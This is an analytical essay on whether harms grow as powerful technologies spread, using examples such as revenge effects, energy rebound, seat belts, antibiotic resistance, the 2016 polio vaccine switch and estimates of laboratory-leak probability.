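# How failures grow as powerful technologies spread, and the unintended consequences of good-faith deployment

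## What is claimed, and the terms the claim needs

Many writers on technology hold that a powerful invention does more harm, and more kinds of harm, as more people adopt it, even when those who release it mean well. The claim comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms), medicines, aircraft, industrial chemicals and software. Some who accept the claim want to limit who can obtain the technology, while others would rather make societies better at absorbing its failures.

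Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, makes the claim in *The Coming Wave* (2023), his book with Michael Bhaskar about AI and synthetic biology. In an extract, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), he writes that potential harms grow as tools become more powerful and more widely accessible. His main reason is that makers "quickly lose control over the path their inventions take". Other people copy an invention, adapt it and use it for their own purposes. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, but most buyers wanted music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. Suleyman adds that a more powerful technology becomes more ingrained in daily life, so its problems tend to "escalate in parallel with its capabilities". He concludes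 that societies need containment, meaning the ability to limit, control or shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use.

Power and access are separate variables, although Suleyman's sentence combines them. Nuclear weapons became far more powerful while only a handful of states held them, and the phonograph reached millions of homes without becoming dangerous. Evidence that more powerful tools do more damage is therefore not evidence that wider use does. The word "potential" also makes the claim hard to refute from the historical record, because it is about what could happen.

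Reviewers of Suleyman's book disagree about how far to believe it. Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025), in a *Joint Force Quarterly* review also titled *The Coming Wave*, accepted the diagnosis. They stressed falling cost as a driver of innovation and listed the four features that Suleyman thinks make the new technologies hard to contain: they serve almost any purpose, improve very fast, let a small group have a large effect, and increasingly act on their own. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, in an Air University review with the same title, found the threat overstated. He complained that Suleyman dwells on worst cases and leaves out incremental adaptation, the gradual adjustment that might lead to other outcomes. The reviewers' disagreement is partly about facts, but it is hard to settle while the main terms are loosely defined.

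### Spread, and the technologies that spread furthest

Spread means growth in a technology's users, uses or copies, or in the number of activities that depend on it. These often rise together, but not always. A whole city can depend on one power station. Millions of computers can hold a program their owners never open. The phonograph gained a new kind of use when buyers turned to music, which is different from more people using it to dictate letters. A writer who infers dependence from the number of users should therefore explain why one follows from the other.

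Economists call the technologies that spread furthest "general-purpose technologies", meaning that many sectors use them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out these three criteria in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992). The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives nearly the same definition and includes steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its examples.

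The first mark, pervasiveness, comes from a generic function that many products turn out to need. That function was continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and then the electric motor, and it is binary logic for electronics. It was not obvious beforehand that either would be so widely useful, because sewing, polishing and cutting were hand skills, and few people would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a kind of computing. The second mark is improvement. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than one cent by the time Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote, and each fall in price made the technology worth adopting in sectors that had done without it.

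They call the third mark "innovational complementarities", meaning that an advance in the general-purpose technology makes research in the sectors that use it more productive. Steam-powered factories drove their machines through shafts and belts, so managers had to group the machines near the engine. Electric motors delivered power in small units anywhere on the floor, which let engineers redesign the whole plant around the flow of work. Motors went from under 5 percent of installed horsepower in US manufacturing around 1900 to over 80 percent by 1930. Much of the gain in productivity came from the redesign, not only from cheaper power.

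Such a technology worries people like Suleyman because it can introduce new kinds of failure. Once binary logic controls a car's fuel mixture, for example, a programming mistake can stop the car. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg worried instead about too little innovation. An inventor of a better motor cannot collect all the gains that factories make from it, and a factory that finds a new use for motors cannot collect all the gains that its discovery brings to motor makers. Both sides therefore invest less than would be best for society, and if they deal with each other only at arm's length in the market, innovation is "too little, too late". Any account of the harm from spread must also consider the harm when a useful technology spreads too slowly.

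The claim is not limited to general-purpose technologies. Worley reports that Suleyman counts 24 earlier technologies of that kind and regards the present wave as the 25th, but Suleyman's examples of harm include prescription opioids and the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, which have fairly narrow uses. A fair test of the claim therefore has to include narrower technologies too.

### Unintended, unforeseen and undesirable

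The sociologist Robert K. Merton published the classic analysis of the "unanticipated consequences" of purposeful action in a 1936 article. He was mainly interested in organised action, because organisations usually state their purpose and an observer can compare that purpose with the outcome. Merton named five sources of unanticipated consequences.

- Ignorance. Nobody can know everything that bears on an action. Early enthusiasts for the motor car, in an example of Suleyman's, praised it for ridding the streets of horse dung, and had no conception of global warming.
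- Error. People misjudge a situation, or repeat a habit that worked in different circumstances. In 1996 the internet company AOL introduced a profanity filter that looked for offensive strings of letters, and the filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts.
- Immediate interest. Someone wants the near result so much that he gives no thought to the later one. A farmer who needs this year's harvest irrigates heavily, and over the years salt builds up in the soil and yields fall.
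- Basic values. People do what their values require and do not ask what else will follow. Merton took his case from Max Weber: ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little as a matter of religious duty, so they grew rich, and riches wore away the asceticism.
- Predictions that change behaviour. Karl Marx forecast that workers would sink further into misery. Socialist agitation helped to persuade workers to organise, and their collective bargaining slowed the trend that he had forecast.

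The last of these bears directly on warnings about technology. If a forecast of growing harm leads people to take precautions, and the harm then does not occur, its absence alone does not show whether the forecast was right. Crediting the warning requires evidence that the precautions prevented the harm.

Merton wrote "unanticipated" in 1936, but in his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used "unintended" as though it meant the same thing, as most social scientists now do. An unintended consequence is one the actor did not aim at, while an unanticipated, or unforeseen, consequence is one the actor did not expect. Unforeseen consequences are always unintended, but many unintended consequences are foreseen. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, expects side effects in some patients, does not want them, and judges the treatment worth it. Better forecasting would not help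 those patients, but a different judgement of the trade-off or a better drug might.

It also matters who is in a position to foresee a harm. China's one-child policy limited births while many couples wanted a son, and by 2010 official statistics showed 118 boys born for every 100 girls. No household could foresee that ratio, since each made only its own decision. Officials were better placed to foresee it, and according to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2008), those who drew up the policy did anticipate the imbalance and went ahead. Users of a widespread technology are in much the same position as the households. Each knows his own use, but a harm that arises only from everyone's combined use is visible, if at all, to someone who watches the whole.

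Unintended consequences can also be good. People first took aspirin to relieve pain, but it also helps prevent heart attacks. Econlib's entry on the law of unintended consequences cites Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the process by which people who seek their own gain serve the public interest without meaning to. Whether a consequence is good sometimes depends on whom one asks. Gutenberg wanted to make money from Bibles, but his press helped set off the Scientific Revolution and became the Catholic Church's greatest threat. "Revenge effects", another of Suleyman's terms, are unintended consequences that work against the purpose for which people adopted the technology.

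Good-faith deployment is the release, use or testing of a technology by people who intend benefit and take what they believe to be reasonable care. The definition covers cases where harm was foreseen, as with the doctor, and cases where the care turned out to be inadequate. It excludes a manufacturer who hides a known defect. It describes the conduct of particular people at a particular moment, not that of everyone who later handles the technology. Nobel could sell explosives in good faith to a railway company, and a thief could still steal them from the company's store.

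### Four ways in which failures can escalate

A failure mode is a distinct way a technology, or the system of people around it, can cause harm or stop working. Someone who says that failures escalate with spread may mean that any of four things grows: the number of failure modes, total harm (the harm summed over all uses), harm per use (the average harm from one use), or worst-case harm (the largest harm a single event could cause).

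Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use, so it can rise even as each use becomes safer. Suppose people use a medical device a million times a year and one use in 10,000 injures a patient, which makes 100 injuries a year. Ten years later, the manufacturer has improved the device so that only one use in 100,000 injures anyone, but people use it 100 million times a year, which makes 1,000 injuries. Total harm has risen tenfold because use grew by a factor of 100 while harm per use fell by a factor of only 10. Harm per use matters to a patient deciding whether to accept the device, and total harm matters to a hospital service planning how many beds it needs. Neither figure is enough to judge whether the spread of the device was good, since the 99 million additional treatments may have done far more good than the 900 additional injuries did harm.

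Worst-case harm can change independently of both. In the early years of the example, each fault injured one patient. Suppose that all the devices now run the same software, and that a bad update could injure 50,000 people in a day. If the chance of such an update is one in a thousand each year, it adds an average of 50 injuries a year to the 1,000, which hardly changes the harm per use. In nearly every year it adds none. An analyst with a decade of accident statistics would probably see an excellent and improving record, and could not detect the danger from those statistics.

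The number of failure modes is the least reliable of the four measures. It depends on how finely one divides them, and it rises when investigators look harder, even if the technology has not changed. A new failure mode may also be trivial. Residents of Scunthorpe encountered a kind of failure that did not exist before automatic filters spread, but the harm was only that they could not open an internet account.

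Much of the disagreement over Suleyman's claim arises because people have different measures in mind. His remark about problems that escalate with capabilities could fit any of them. His more recent statements are clearly about the worst case. CBS News, in *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* (2026), quoted his view that more capable AI could pose a "catastrophic threat to human civilization". A falling accident rate would not refute that view, and the possibility of a catastrophe does not show that ordinary use is becoming more dangerous.

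### The argument in premises

Stated in steps, the case for the claim runs roughly as follows.

1. Spread multiplies the uses of a technology.
2. Spread takes those uses beyond the control of the people who designed it.
3. Spread creates dependence, so that more activities suffer when the technology fails.
4. Learning and defence do not keep pace.
5. So harm grows.

None of the premises assumes bad intentions, so the argument, if it works, applies to good-faith deployment. But the premises do not all support the same conclusion. More uses affect total harm. Loss of control mainly affects the number of failure modes, because people use the technology for purposes and in settings it was not designed for. Dependence affects how bad the worst case is. Harm per use need not rise under any of these three premises, and will rise only if the new uses or users are riskier than the old ones.

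The first premise is close to true by definition when spread means more users. It fails when copies or users multiply but actual use does not, as with software that people install and forget. Even when the premise is true, total harm may not grow, because the new uses may replace something worse. Each car journey in 1910 was one more use of the car and often one fewer use of a horse, so counting only the harms from cars would overstate how much their spread added to total harm.

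Whether designers lose control depends on what they hand over. A maker who sells a stick of dynamite can't control it after the sale. A company that runs a program on its own computers and gives customers access over the internet can change or withdraw it at any time. The second premise would be false of a technology whose designer kept this kind of control as it spread. The premise would matter less if someone else, such as a licensing authority or a profession with strict rules, exercised the control the designer had lost.

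The third premise would be false only if users kept a working alternative. They could buy from several suppliers whose products share no parts, or continue to practise the older method. But the National Science Board points to network effects, which draw people towards the same product because it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Complementary inventions can also leave users without an alternative. For example, a factory laid out for electric motors no longer has the shafts and belts it would need to go back.

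The claim depends most on the fourth premise, and what would make that premise false depends on the measure. For harm per use, any steady improvement that outweighs the risks of new uses and new users is enough. For total harm, harm per use must fall at least as fast as the number of uses rises. In the medical device example, use grew a hundredfold, so safety needed to improve a hundredfold, but the manufacturer improved it only tenfold. Defence against deliberate misuse keeps up if the technology, or the money and attention that come with its spread, helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Worley's complaint about incremental adaptation is strongest here, because if people adjust quickly enough as they go, the first three premises can all be true while total harm stays level or falls. Adjusting in time is harder for worst-case harm, because people learn mostly from accidents that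 have already happened, and a society may not experience a smaller version of the largest accident first.

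## Revenge effects: when a remedy works against its purpose

Edward Tenner, a historian of technology, coined the term "revenge effect" in his book *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). He had noticed that people find ways around safety precautions. In an Invention & Technology interview, also titled *Why Things Bite Back*, he recalled that the early buyers of antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers who used them to drive faster and in worse conditions, and so may have had more accidents. He then looked for the same pattern in medicine, farming, offices and sport, and sorted his findings into five kinds.

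A rearranging effect moves a problem somewhere else. Air conditioning cools a subway train but heats the platform, by as much as 10 degrees Fahrenheit according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Why Things Bite Back*. A repeating effect occurs when a tool makes a task quicker and people respond by doing it more often. According to Farnam Street's blog post *When Technology Takes Revenge*, better household appliances raised standards of cleanliness, so people spend at least as long on housework as before. A recomplicating effect removes one difficulty and adds others. Push-button telephones were quicker to dial than rotary ones, but voice menus and extra dialling codes used up the time saved.

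The other two kinds are regenerating and recongesting effects, and Merrill's (1999) review of *Why Things Bite Back* gives an example of each. A regenerating effect multiplies the original problem. Evidence suggests that Tel Aviv suffered more damage in the 1991 Gulf War after Patriot missiles arrived to shoot down Iraqi Scuds, even though Iraq was firing fewer Scuds by then. The interceptions may have caused this by scattering more debris. A recongesting effect fills the space a technology has opened, as traffic fills a new ring road.

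Some revenge effects appear only when many people use a technology. Air conditioners noticeably warm a street only when there are many of them, and a ring road slows down only when many drivers take it. Tenner gives the example of car alarms. Once enough cars have them, thieves who can no longer hot-wire a parked car may take one from its driver at gunpoint. Other revenge effects don't depend on the number of users. A long telephone menu wastes a caller's time even if few other people use it.

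### Side effects, trade-offs, breakdowns and misuse

A bad result of a technology is a revenge effect only if it works against the technology's purpose, and many bad results do not. Merrill quotes Tenner's example of chemotherapy. Baldness is a side effect because it does not interfere with the attack on the cancer, but a second, equally lethal cancer is a revenge effect because patients accept the treatment to avoid dying of cancer.

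Tenner distinguishes revenge effects from trade-offs with an example from air travel, which Farnam Street quotes. It is a trade-off if safety rules raise fares, because passengers pay more money for more safety. But a rule requiring a separate, paid seat for every infant could have a revenge effect. If many families decided to drive instead, more children could die in transport accidents than if airlines had kept letting parents hold babies on their laps.

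The physicist Trefil, in *Doing Better, Feeling Worse*, separates revenge effects from breakdowns. A flat tyre is a breakdown, whereas roads jammed with drivers who all chose the car for its convenience are a revenge effect. Revenge effects also differ from misuse, in which someone uses a technology for a purpose its adopters never had, as when a thief opens a safe with stolen dynamite. A carjacker who takes an occupied car because parked cars have alarms is responding to the alarm rather than using it, and his response defeats the owner's reason for fitting it.

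The distinction between side effects and revenge effects is less clear than the chemotherapy example suggests. A review of Tenner's book in the London Review of Books objected that it depends on how one describes the innovators' intention. Tenner thinks better equipment and sports medicine have made some sports more boring. This is a revenge effect if the innovators wanted to make sport more interesting, and a side effect if they only wanted athletes to win. I see no definition that would remove the problem, but an analyst can reduce it by identifying the purpose adopters stated at the time before looking at the results.

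 A vaccination programme with a published plan makes that easy. Sport doesn't, since nobody ever chose one purpose for all of it.

### Comparing the gain with the induced loss

A real revenge effect may still be small. Merrill describes revenge effects as partly negating an advantage, while Farnam Street requires them to reverse the benefit for at least a few users. An analyst can tell erosion from reversal by comparing two quantities in the same unit. The intended gain is what the remedy would achieve if nothing and nobody responded to it. The induced loss is the harm the remedy causes, usually through such a response, counting only the kind of harm it was meant to reduce. A loss smaller than the gain erodes the benefit, while a larger one reverses it and leaves people worse off by their own measure than if they had never adopted the remedy.

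Airbags are a rare case in which both the lives saved and the lives lost have been counted. In *Silent revenge of the gypsy moth* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Tenner, the computer scientist John McCarthy cited official US figures that airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 22 infants. The deaths equalled about 1.5 percent of the lives saved, but a baby in a front seat was probably safer without an airbag. Engineers were already redesigning the system to fix this problem without giving up airbags.

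Often only half of the comparison is available. Merrill quotes Tenner's figures for Philadelphia, where automatic alarms summoned the police 157,000 times in three years of the early 1990s. All but 3,000 of those calls were false, and the false ones took up the working time of 58 police officers. Merrill concludes that overall security "may well have declined". That is possible, but the conclusion requires an estimate of the crimes those officers would otherwise have prevented, and he gives none. The figures show only that the alarms wasted a large amount of police time.

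### Energy rebound

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the best-known revenge effect in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount burned, because the heat and power it provides would become cheaper and people would buy more of them. He noted that Scottish ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

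Economists now measure the effect with a simple formula:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a driver covers 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres, or 1,200 litres a year. A new car needs half as much fuel, so the expected saving is 600 litres. But each kilometre now costs less, so the driver covers 18,000 kilometres and burns 720 litres. The actual saving is 480 litres. The extra driving uses the other 120 litres, or 20 percent of the expected saving, and this percentage is called the rebound. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent, efficiency increases fuel use, which economists call "backfire". For that to happen, this driver would have to cover more than 30,000 kilometres a year.

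Jevons's figures suggest backfire but do not prove it, because railways and shipbuilders would have wanted far more iron in 1863 than in 1830 even if the furnaces had not improved. That demand explains part of the tenfold increase. Later estimates for households are much lower. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell put the direct rebound for heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries at probably under 30 percent. That figure covers only extra use of the same service. Households also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, and cheaper energy services can speed up economic growth. In a 2021 review of economy-wide studies, Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. These wider estimates are less certain than the household ones because they depend heavily on the economic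 model, but most of the evidence indicates that rebound reduces energy savings without eliminating them.

Rebound is a revenge effect only for someone whose purpose was to save fuel, such as a government with an emissions target. A family that insulates a cold house and then keeps it warmer burns more fuel than an engineer predicted, but if the family insulated the house to be warmer, the extra heat is part of the gain.

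### Seat belts and risk compensation

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman applied similar reasoning to car safety. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths in the United States would have been 20 percent higher without legally required safety devices. Peltzman argued that those studies left out drivers' behaviour. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or pay less attention. He concluded that such responses, together with the safety that buyers would have demanded anyway, offset the gain almost completely. Some of his year-to-year data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, though his comparison between states did not show that pattern.

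Later work on seat belts contradicted Peltzman's conclusion that more careless driving roughly cancelled the safety gain. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use with deaths across American states, using the fact that the states had introduced seat belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, and they found no significant support for the idea that belts encourage careless driving. The reduction was smaller than federal officials had assumed, so Peltzman had some basis for doubting the engineering estimates.

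Tenner has partly moved away from the antilock-brake story. In *Essays from Edward Tenner*, Tenner (2025) writes that claims of futility for seat belts and antilock brakes look mistaken as general long-term rules, though they may apply while an innovation is a novelty. He remembers a colleague showing off antilock brakes to him on an icy back road. A plausible reason for the difference is that the first people to buy a safety device may be unusual and may want to try it out. Once every new car has one, most drivers never chose it and many hardly think about it. If so, the revenge effect per user shrinks as the device spreads to ordinary drivers, the opposite of what Suleyman's claim would lead one to expect.

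The evidence also counts against "risk homeostasis", the theory that people always adjust their behaviour until they face the same level of risk as before. If the theory were true, no safety device could work for long, and roads would be as deadly per kilometre as they were before seat belts. The London Review of Books notes that Tenner never endorsed the theory.

### Antibiotic resistance

Bacteria respond to antibiotics more reliably than drivers respond to safety devices. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones with less competition, so they multiply. Insects become resistant to pesticides in the same way. The London Review of Books considered this the clearest of Tenner's mechanisms but complained that he had no general mechanism for other revenge effects, since nothing in a telephone system gains by thwarting its users. Revenge effects are therefore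 easiest to foresee where a remedy acts on something that can adapt to it, such as a microbe, an insect or a thief.

The latest global figures come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which drew on 520 million records and used statistical models to estimate figures for countries with no data. According to its results, as reported in the review *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, resistance was associated with 4.71 million deaths in 2021, including 1.14 million directly attributable to it. The smaller number is the better measure of the loss resistance causes, because it estimates the deaths that would not have occurred if the same infections had been treatable. The larger number includes everyone whose death involved a resistant infection, some of whom would have died even if the drugs had worked. The researchers expect directly attributable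 deaths to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 if present trends continue.

The intended gain is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people would die each year without any antibiotics. McCarthy judged in 1996 that medicine was still ahead, and pointed to the fall in American deaths from tuberculosis. This is a weak example, because those deaths had fallen a long way before the first effective drug arrived in the 1940s. But there is another reason to expect resistance to erode the gain rather than reverse it. A patient whose infection resists every antibiotic is in roughly the same position as a patient with that infection in 1930, so resistance can cancel what antibiotics achieved against a disease but can't easily push deaths from it above the old level. The main exception is treatments that rely on antibiotics, such as transplants and chemotherapy. Someone who dies of a resistant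 infection after a transplant might not have had the operation if antibiotics had never existed.

This loss, unlike the one from seat belts, tends to grow with use. Every course of treatment favours resistant bacteria, and most of the harm falls on later patients. To slow the process, Tenner recommended that doctors stop prescribing antibiotics for viral infections, where they do no good, and that patients finish every course. Some infectious disease specialists have since disputed the advice about finishing, because longer treatment gives resistant bacteria more time to take over. Other measures reduce the number of infections. Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, mainly because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care.

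### The 2016 polio vaccine switch

The oral polio vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus, has helped reduce polio cases by more than 99.9 percent since the Global Polio Eradication Initiative began in 1988. But the weakened virus multiplies in the gut, and in rare cases it mutates back into a form that paralyses. This can happen within weeks in a vaccinated child. It can also happen as the virus spreads through a community where few people are immune, and then it can cause an outbreak.

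Polio has three types, and the live vaccine used to cover all of them. The last known case of naturally occurring type 2 was in 1999. After that, the type 2 part of the vaccine mainly protected children against virus that had come from the vaccine itself. The three-type vaccine was paralysing an estimated 200 to 400 children directly each year, some of them through type 2, and outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 paralysed more. So over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced it with a vaccine against types 1 and 3 only. As a safeguard, health officials asked countries to give children at least one injection of killed vaccine, which cannot revert to a form that causes disease. They also kept a stockpile of live type 2 vaccine to fight outbreaks.

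*Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) reviewed the results for the Initiative. In the eight years after the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 virus affected 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, and the Initiative spent over $1.8 billion on outbreak response. The virus had caused 318 cases of paralysis in the six years and four months before the switch. Molodecky and Sutter call this a tenfold increase. Per year, cases rose roughly eightfold, from about 50 to over 410.

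*Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV) to bivalent*, a draft report from April 2024, called the switch "an unqualified failure". The final report in September called it "a failure". It also accused the programme's leaders only of inability to recognise the problem, where the draft had said "inability or unwillingness". Both versions say the main cause of the failure was that the programme could not stop outbreaks once they had begun.

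The best evidence for that diagnosis is the difference between countries. Pakistan and Syria had outbreaks soon after the switch and ended them quickly with many large vaccination campaigns. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not end theirs this way, and the virus spread to their neighbours. The crisis came in the fourth year, when cases rose from 84 to 544. In that year, 42 percent of detections were in areas that recent campaigns in the same country had left out, and for 44 percent the next campaign came more than three months after headquarters heard of the detection. Type 2 paralyses only about one in 2,000 people it infects, so the virus has usually spread a long way by the time the first case appears.

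Some mistakes preceded the switch. Nobody had defined in advance what would count as failure. The planners had required a supply of killed vaccine before going ahead, but went ahead with about half of what they needed. They also settled for a stockpile of 519 million doses of live type 2 vaccine, after first planning for 750 million. Manufacturers had already stopped making that vaccine in bulk, under rules meant to contain the virus, so the programme could neither replenish the stockpile quickly nor return to the old vaccine.

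Much of this was poor execution, but the remedy also worked against its own purpose. When routine vaccination with live type 2 virus stopped, each new group of babies grew up without gut immunity to type 2, which killed vaccine does little to provide. Any surviving type 2 virus could then spread more easily. The main way to stop it was live type 2 vaccine, which could start new outbreaks among the same children. Of the separate strains that emerged after the switch, 22 of 26 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and all 14 in Nigeria came from live type 2 vaccine used within the same country. A newer, more genetically stable vaccine, which officials had hoped would solve the problem, had given rise to at least 15 more strains by May 2024.

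The planners knew that the first two years would be critical and that slow responses could lead to a spiral of outbreaks and vaccination, so the result was foreseen, though unintended. I would call it a revenge effect whose size depended on execution.

Fast, wide vaccination campaigns kept the type 2 polio outbreak small in Syria, but the outbreak in the Congo grew because campaigns there were slow and narrow. Type 2 virus was most likely to survive where health services were least able to run fast, wide campaigns, so a plan that relied on them was fragile from the start.

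On a rough estimate, the switch did more harm than good in its first eight years. The estimate assumes that without the switch, outbreaks would have gone on paralysing about 50 children a year, or 400 over the eight years. On that assumption, the switch added about 2,900 outbreak cases. It also ended most of the paralysis that the type 2 component had caused directly in vaccinated children, which the tenfold figure leaves out. To offset the added cases, it would have had to prevent about 360 of these direct cases a year. That is close to the top of the range for all three types together, and the switch removed only type 2.

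The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of 50 cases a year. Molodecky and Sutter expected vaccine-derived outbreaks to become more common anyway, because countries were holding fewer preventive campaigns. A later switch, with enough killed vaccine available, might also have done better than either course. For the eventual withdrawal of types 1 and 3, Molodecky and Sutter recommend ending all current outbreaks first, continuing production so that countries can reverse the decision, and considering withdrawal region by region, starting where the risk is lowest.

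### Whether the examples are typical

Lists of revenge effects leave out the remedies that worked. The sociologist Eugene Rosa made this complaint in a letter to the editor, printed in Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997). He found a "lopsided asymmetry" in Tenner's book, since people are just as bad at predicting pleasant surprises as unpleasant ones. Tenner conceded that the book emphasises the negative, partly to keep its length manageable. His examples of good surprises included the Rolamite, a small roller device from the 1960s that disappointed its inventor in almost every market but later proved to be the best available sensor for airbags.

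*Is Technology our Enemy?*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, points out that many inventions work before anyone understands why, which is a reason to expect surprises of both kinds. But this does not tell us how often the surprise defeats the purpose. McCarthy raised the same difficulty with the gypsy moth, which a would-be silk producer brought to the United States in the nineteenth century and which has damaged forests ever since. The moth was a disaster, but some of the many other introductions of foreign species gave America its horses and cattle. He doubted whether anyone at the time could have known whether the moth would be harmful or useful.

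The objection holds against any claim about how common revenge effects are, but not against individual cases where both the gain and the loss have been measured. Measurement also often makes those cases less alarming. Airbags, seat belts and efficient cars became standard examples because they seemed to backfire, but in each case the best estimates put the loss below the gain. If even examples picked for their irony mostly show only a partial loss of benefit, full reversal is probably rarer still among remedies in general.

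To estimate how often remedies have revenge effects, a researcher would have to list the remedies adopted in a field in a given year, before knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them. Tenner's evidence began as a folder of clippings and photocopies he kept in the 1980s, and people seldom have a reason to clip an article about a remedy that works as expected.

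## Repetition: how rare failures become likely

A technology can cause more harm as it spreads, even when no remedy backfires. If each use carries a small chance of failure, more uses bring more failures, and two formulas describe how quickly failures increase.

Let p be the chance that one trial fails, where a trial may be a single use or a year of operation. The chance that it doesn't fail is 1 − p. If n trials are independent, the chance that none of them fails is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

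chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

expected number of failures = np

Suppose each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Over 100 trials, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5 percent, and the expected number of failures is 0.1, which is nearly the same figure. Over 1,000 trials, the chance is 63 percent and the expected number is 1. Over 5,000 trials, the chance is above 99 percent and can hardly rise further, but the expected number is 5 and keeps growing with more trials. The chance of at least one failure matters most when a single failure would be a disaster, while the expected number matters more when each failure does limited damage, because total harm grows with the number of failures.

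The first formula assumes that p is the same for every trial and that the trials are independent. Experience may lower p as use grows. Independence fails when trials share a cause. Lynn Klotz (2019) recounts in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* that a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years because its staff thought they had killed them. One faulty procedure was behind all of these shipments. Dependence leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but bunches them together. If 1,000 trials either all fail or all succeed, and the chance that they fail is one in 1,000, the expected number of failures is still 1, but the chance of seeing any failure is only 0.1 percent.

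### Fourteen influenza laboratories

Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite an estimate by Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, of the risk of a release from 14 laboratories that work on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. The estimated probability of a release is about 0.003 per laboratory per year, and the estimated chance of at least one release among the 14 laboratories in five years is 15.8 percent.

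These two numbers do not quite fit together. Fourteen laboratories working for five years make 70 laboratory-years, so the rounded rate gives about 19 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^70 = 0.190

The unrounded rate resolves the difference. Klotz (2019), in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, counted ten relevant infections in 4,067 facility-years at American institutions registered to hold dangerous pathogens. Ten divided by 4,067 is 0.00246, and

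1 − (1 − 0.00246)^70 = 0.158

A "release" here means that a worker caught an infection in the laboratory and nobody detected or reported it in time, so the worker could have carried it home, whether or not anyone outside fell ill. Most of the ten infections were with bacteria that rarely pass between people, such as *Brucella*. Klotz used them as a substitute because there are few data on escapes of potential pandemic viruses. He argued that human error causes most accidents, and that people make mistakes at much the same rate whatever they are handling. Human error accounted for 67 percent of incidents in one American dataset and 79 percent in another. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023) also attributes most accidents to avoidable human error. But the chance that a mistake infects someone also depends on the microbe and the protective equipment, which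 Klotz's argument does not cover.

Klotz tried several other rates in the same formula, and the results differ enormously.

| Basis for the rate | Releases per facility per year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times safer than the registered average | 0.00025 | 1.7 percent |
| Registered institutions, clear cases only | 0.00246 | 15.8 percent |
| Registered institutions, with four doubtful cases | 0.00344 | 21.4 percent |
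| Reports to the National Institutes of Health, lower rate | 0.016 | 67.7 percent |
| Reports to the National Institutes of Health, higher rate | 0.0284 | 86.7 percent |

The lowest rate reflects Ron Fouchier's guess that his Rotterdam laboratory, which created one of the viruses, was at least ten times safer than average. Klotz thought this plausible for mechanical failures but not for human ones. The two highest rates are probably too high because they include only the 58 institutions that reported at least one incident and leave out the safe years of institutions with nothing to report.

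The middle estimate of 15.8 percent is itself uncertain. With only ten cases, a standard 95 percent interval for the rate gives a five-year chance of about 8 to 27 percent. Klotz's table lists the ten infections in only seven entries, one of which covers three workers with tularaemia. If all three caught it from one source, they amount to one failure. Counting entries instead of people lowers the five-year chance to about 11 percent. The rate may also have changed over time. Six of the ten infections occurred in the first six years, which contained little more than a third of the facility-years, but that could easily be chance.

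Klotz then estimated the risk of a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a release by 15 percent, his figure for the chance that a release would cause a pandemic. The result is about 2.4 percent over five years, which he gives as 2.5. The 15 percent figure has weak support. Klotz based it partly on a range of 5 to 15 percent from *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), but that range is the chance that nobody detects the escape.

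Merler and colleagues simulated the spread of influenza from one infected worker at a Dutch laboratory. Without intervention, the chance of an outbreak was about 25 percent if each case infected 1.1 others on average, and over 80 percent if each infected more than two. With contact tracing, quarantine and school closures, the chance stayed below 10 percent as long as each case infected fewer than 1.5 others. The harm from a release therefore depends heavily on the virus and on how quickly officials respond.

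### More laboratories, and nobody adding up the risk

*High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the boom in laboratory building that followed the anthrax letters of 2001. It found that the number of level 3 laboratories registered with the main federal programme rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The true total was unknown because laboratories that did not hold listed pathogens did not have to register. None of the 12 federal agencies GAO asked was responsible for tracking all the laboratories, and nobody was working out their combined risk or whether it grew in proportion to their number.

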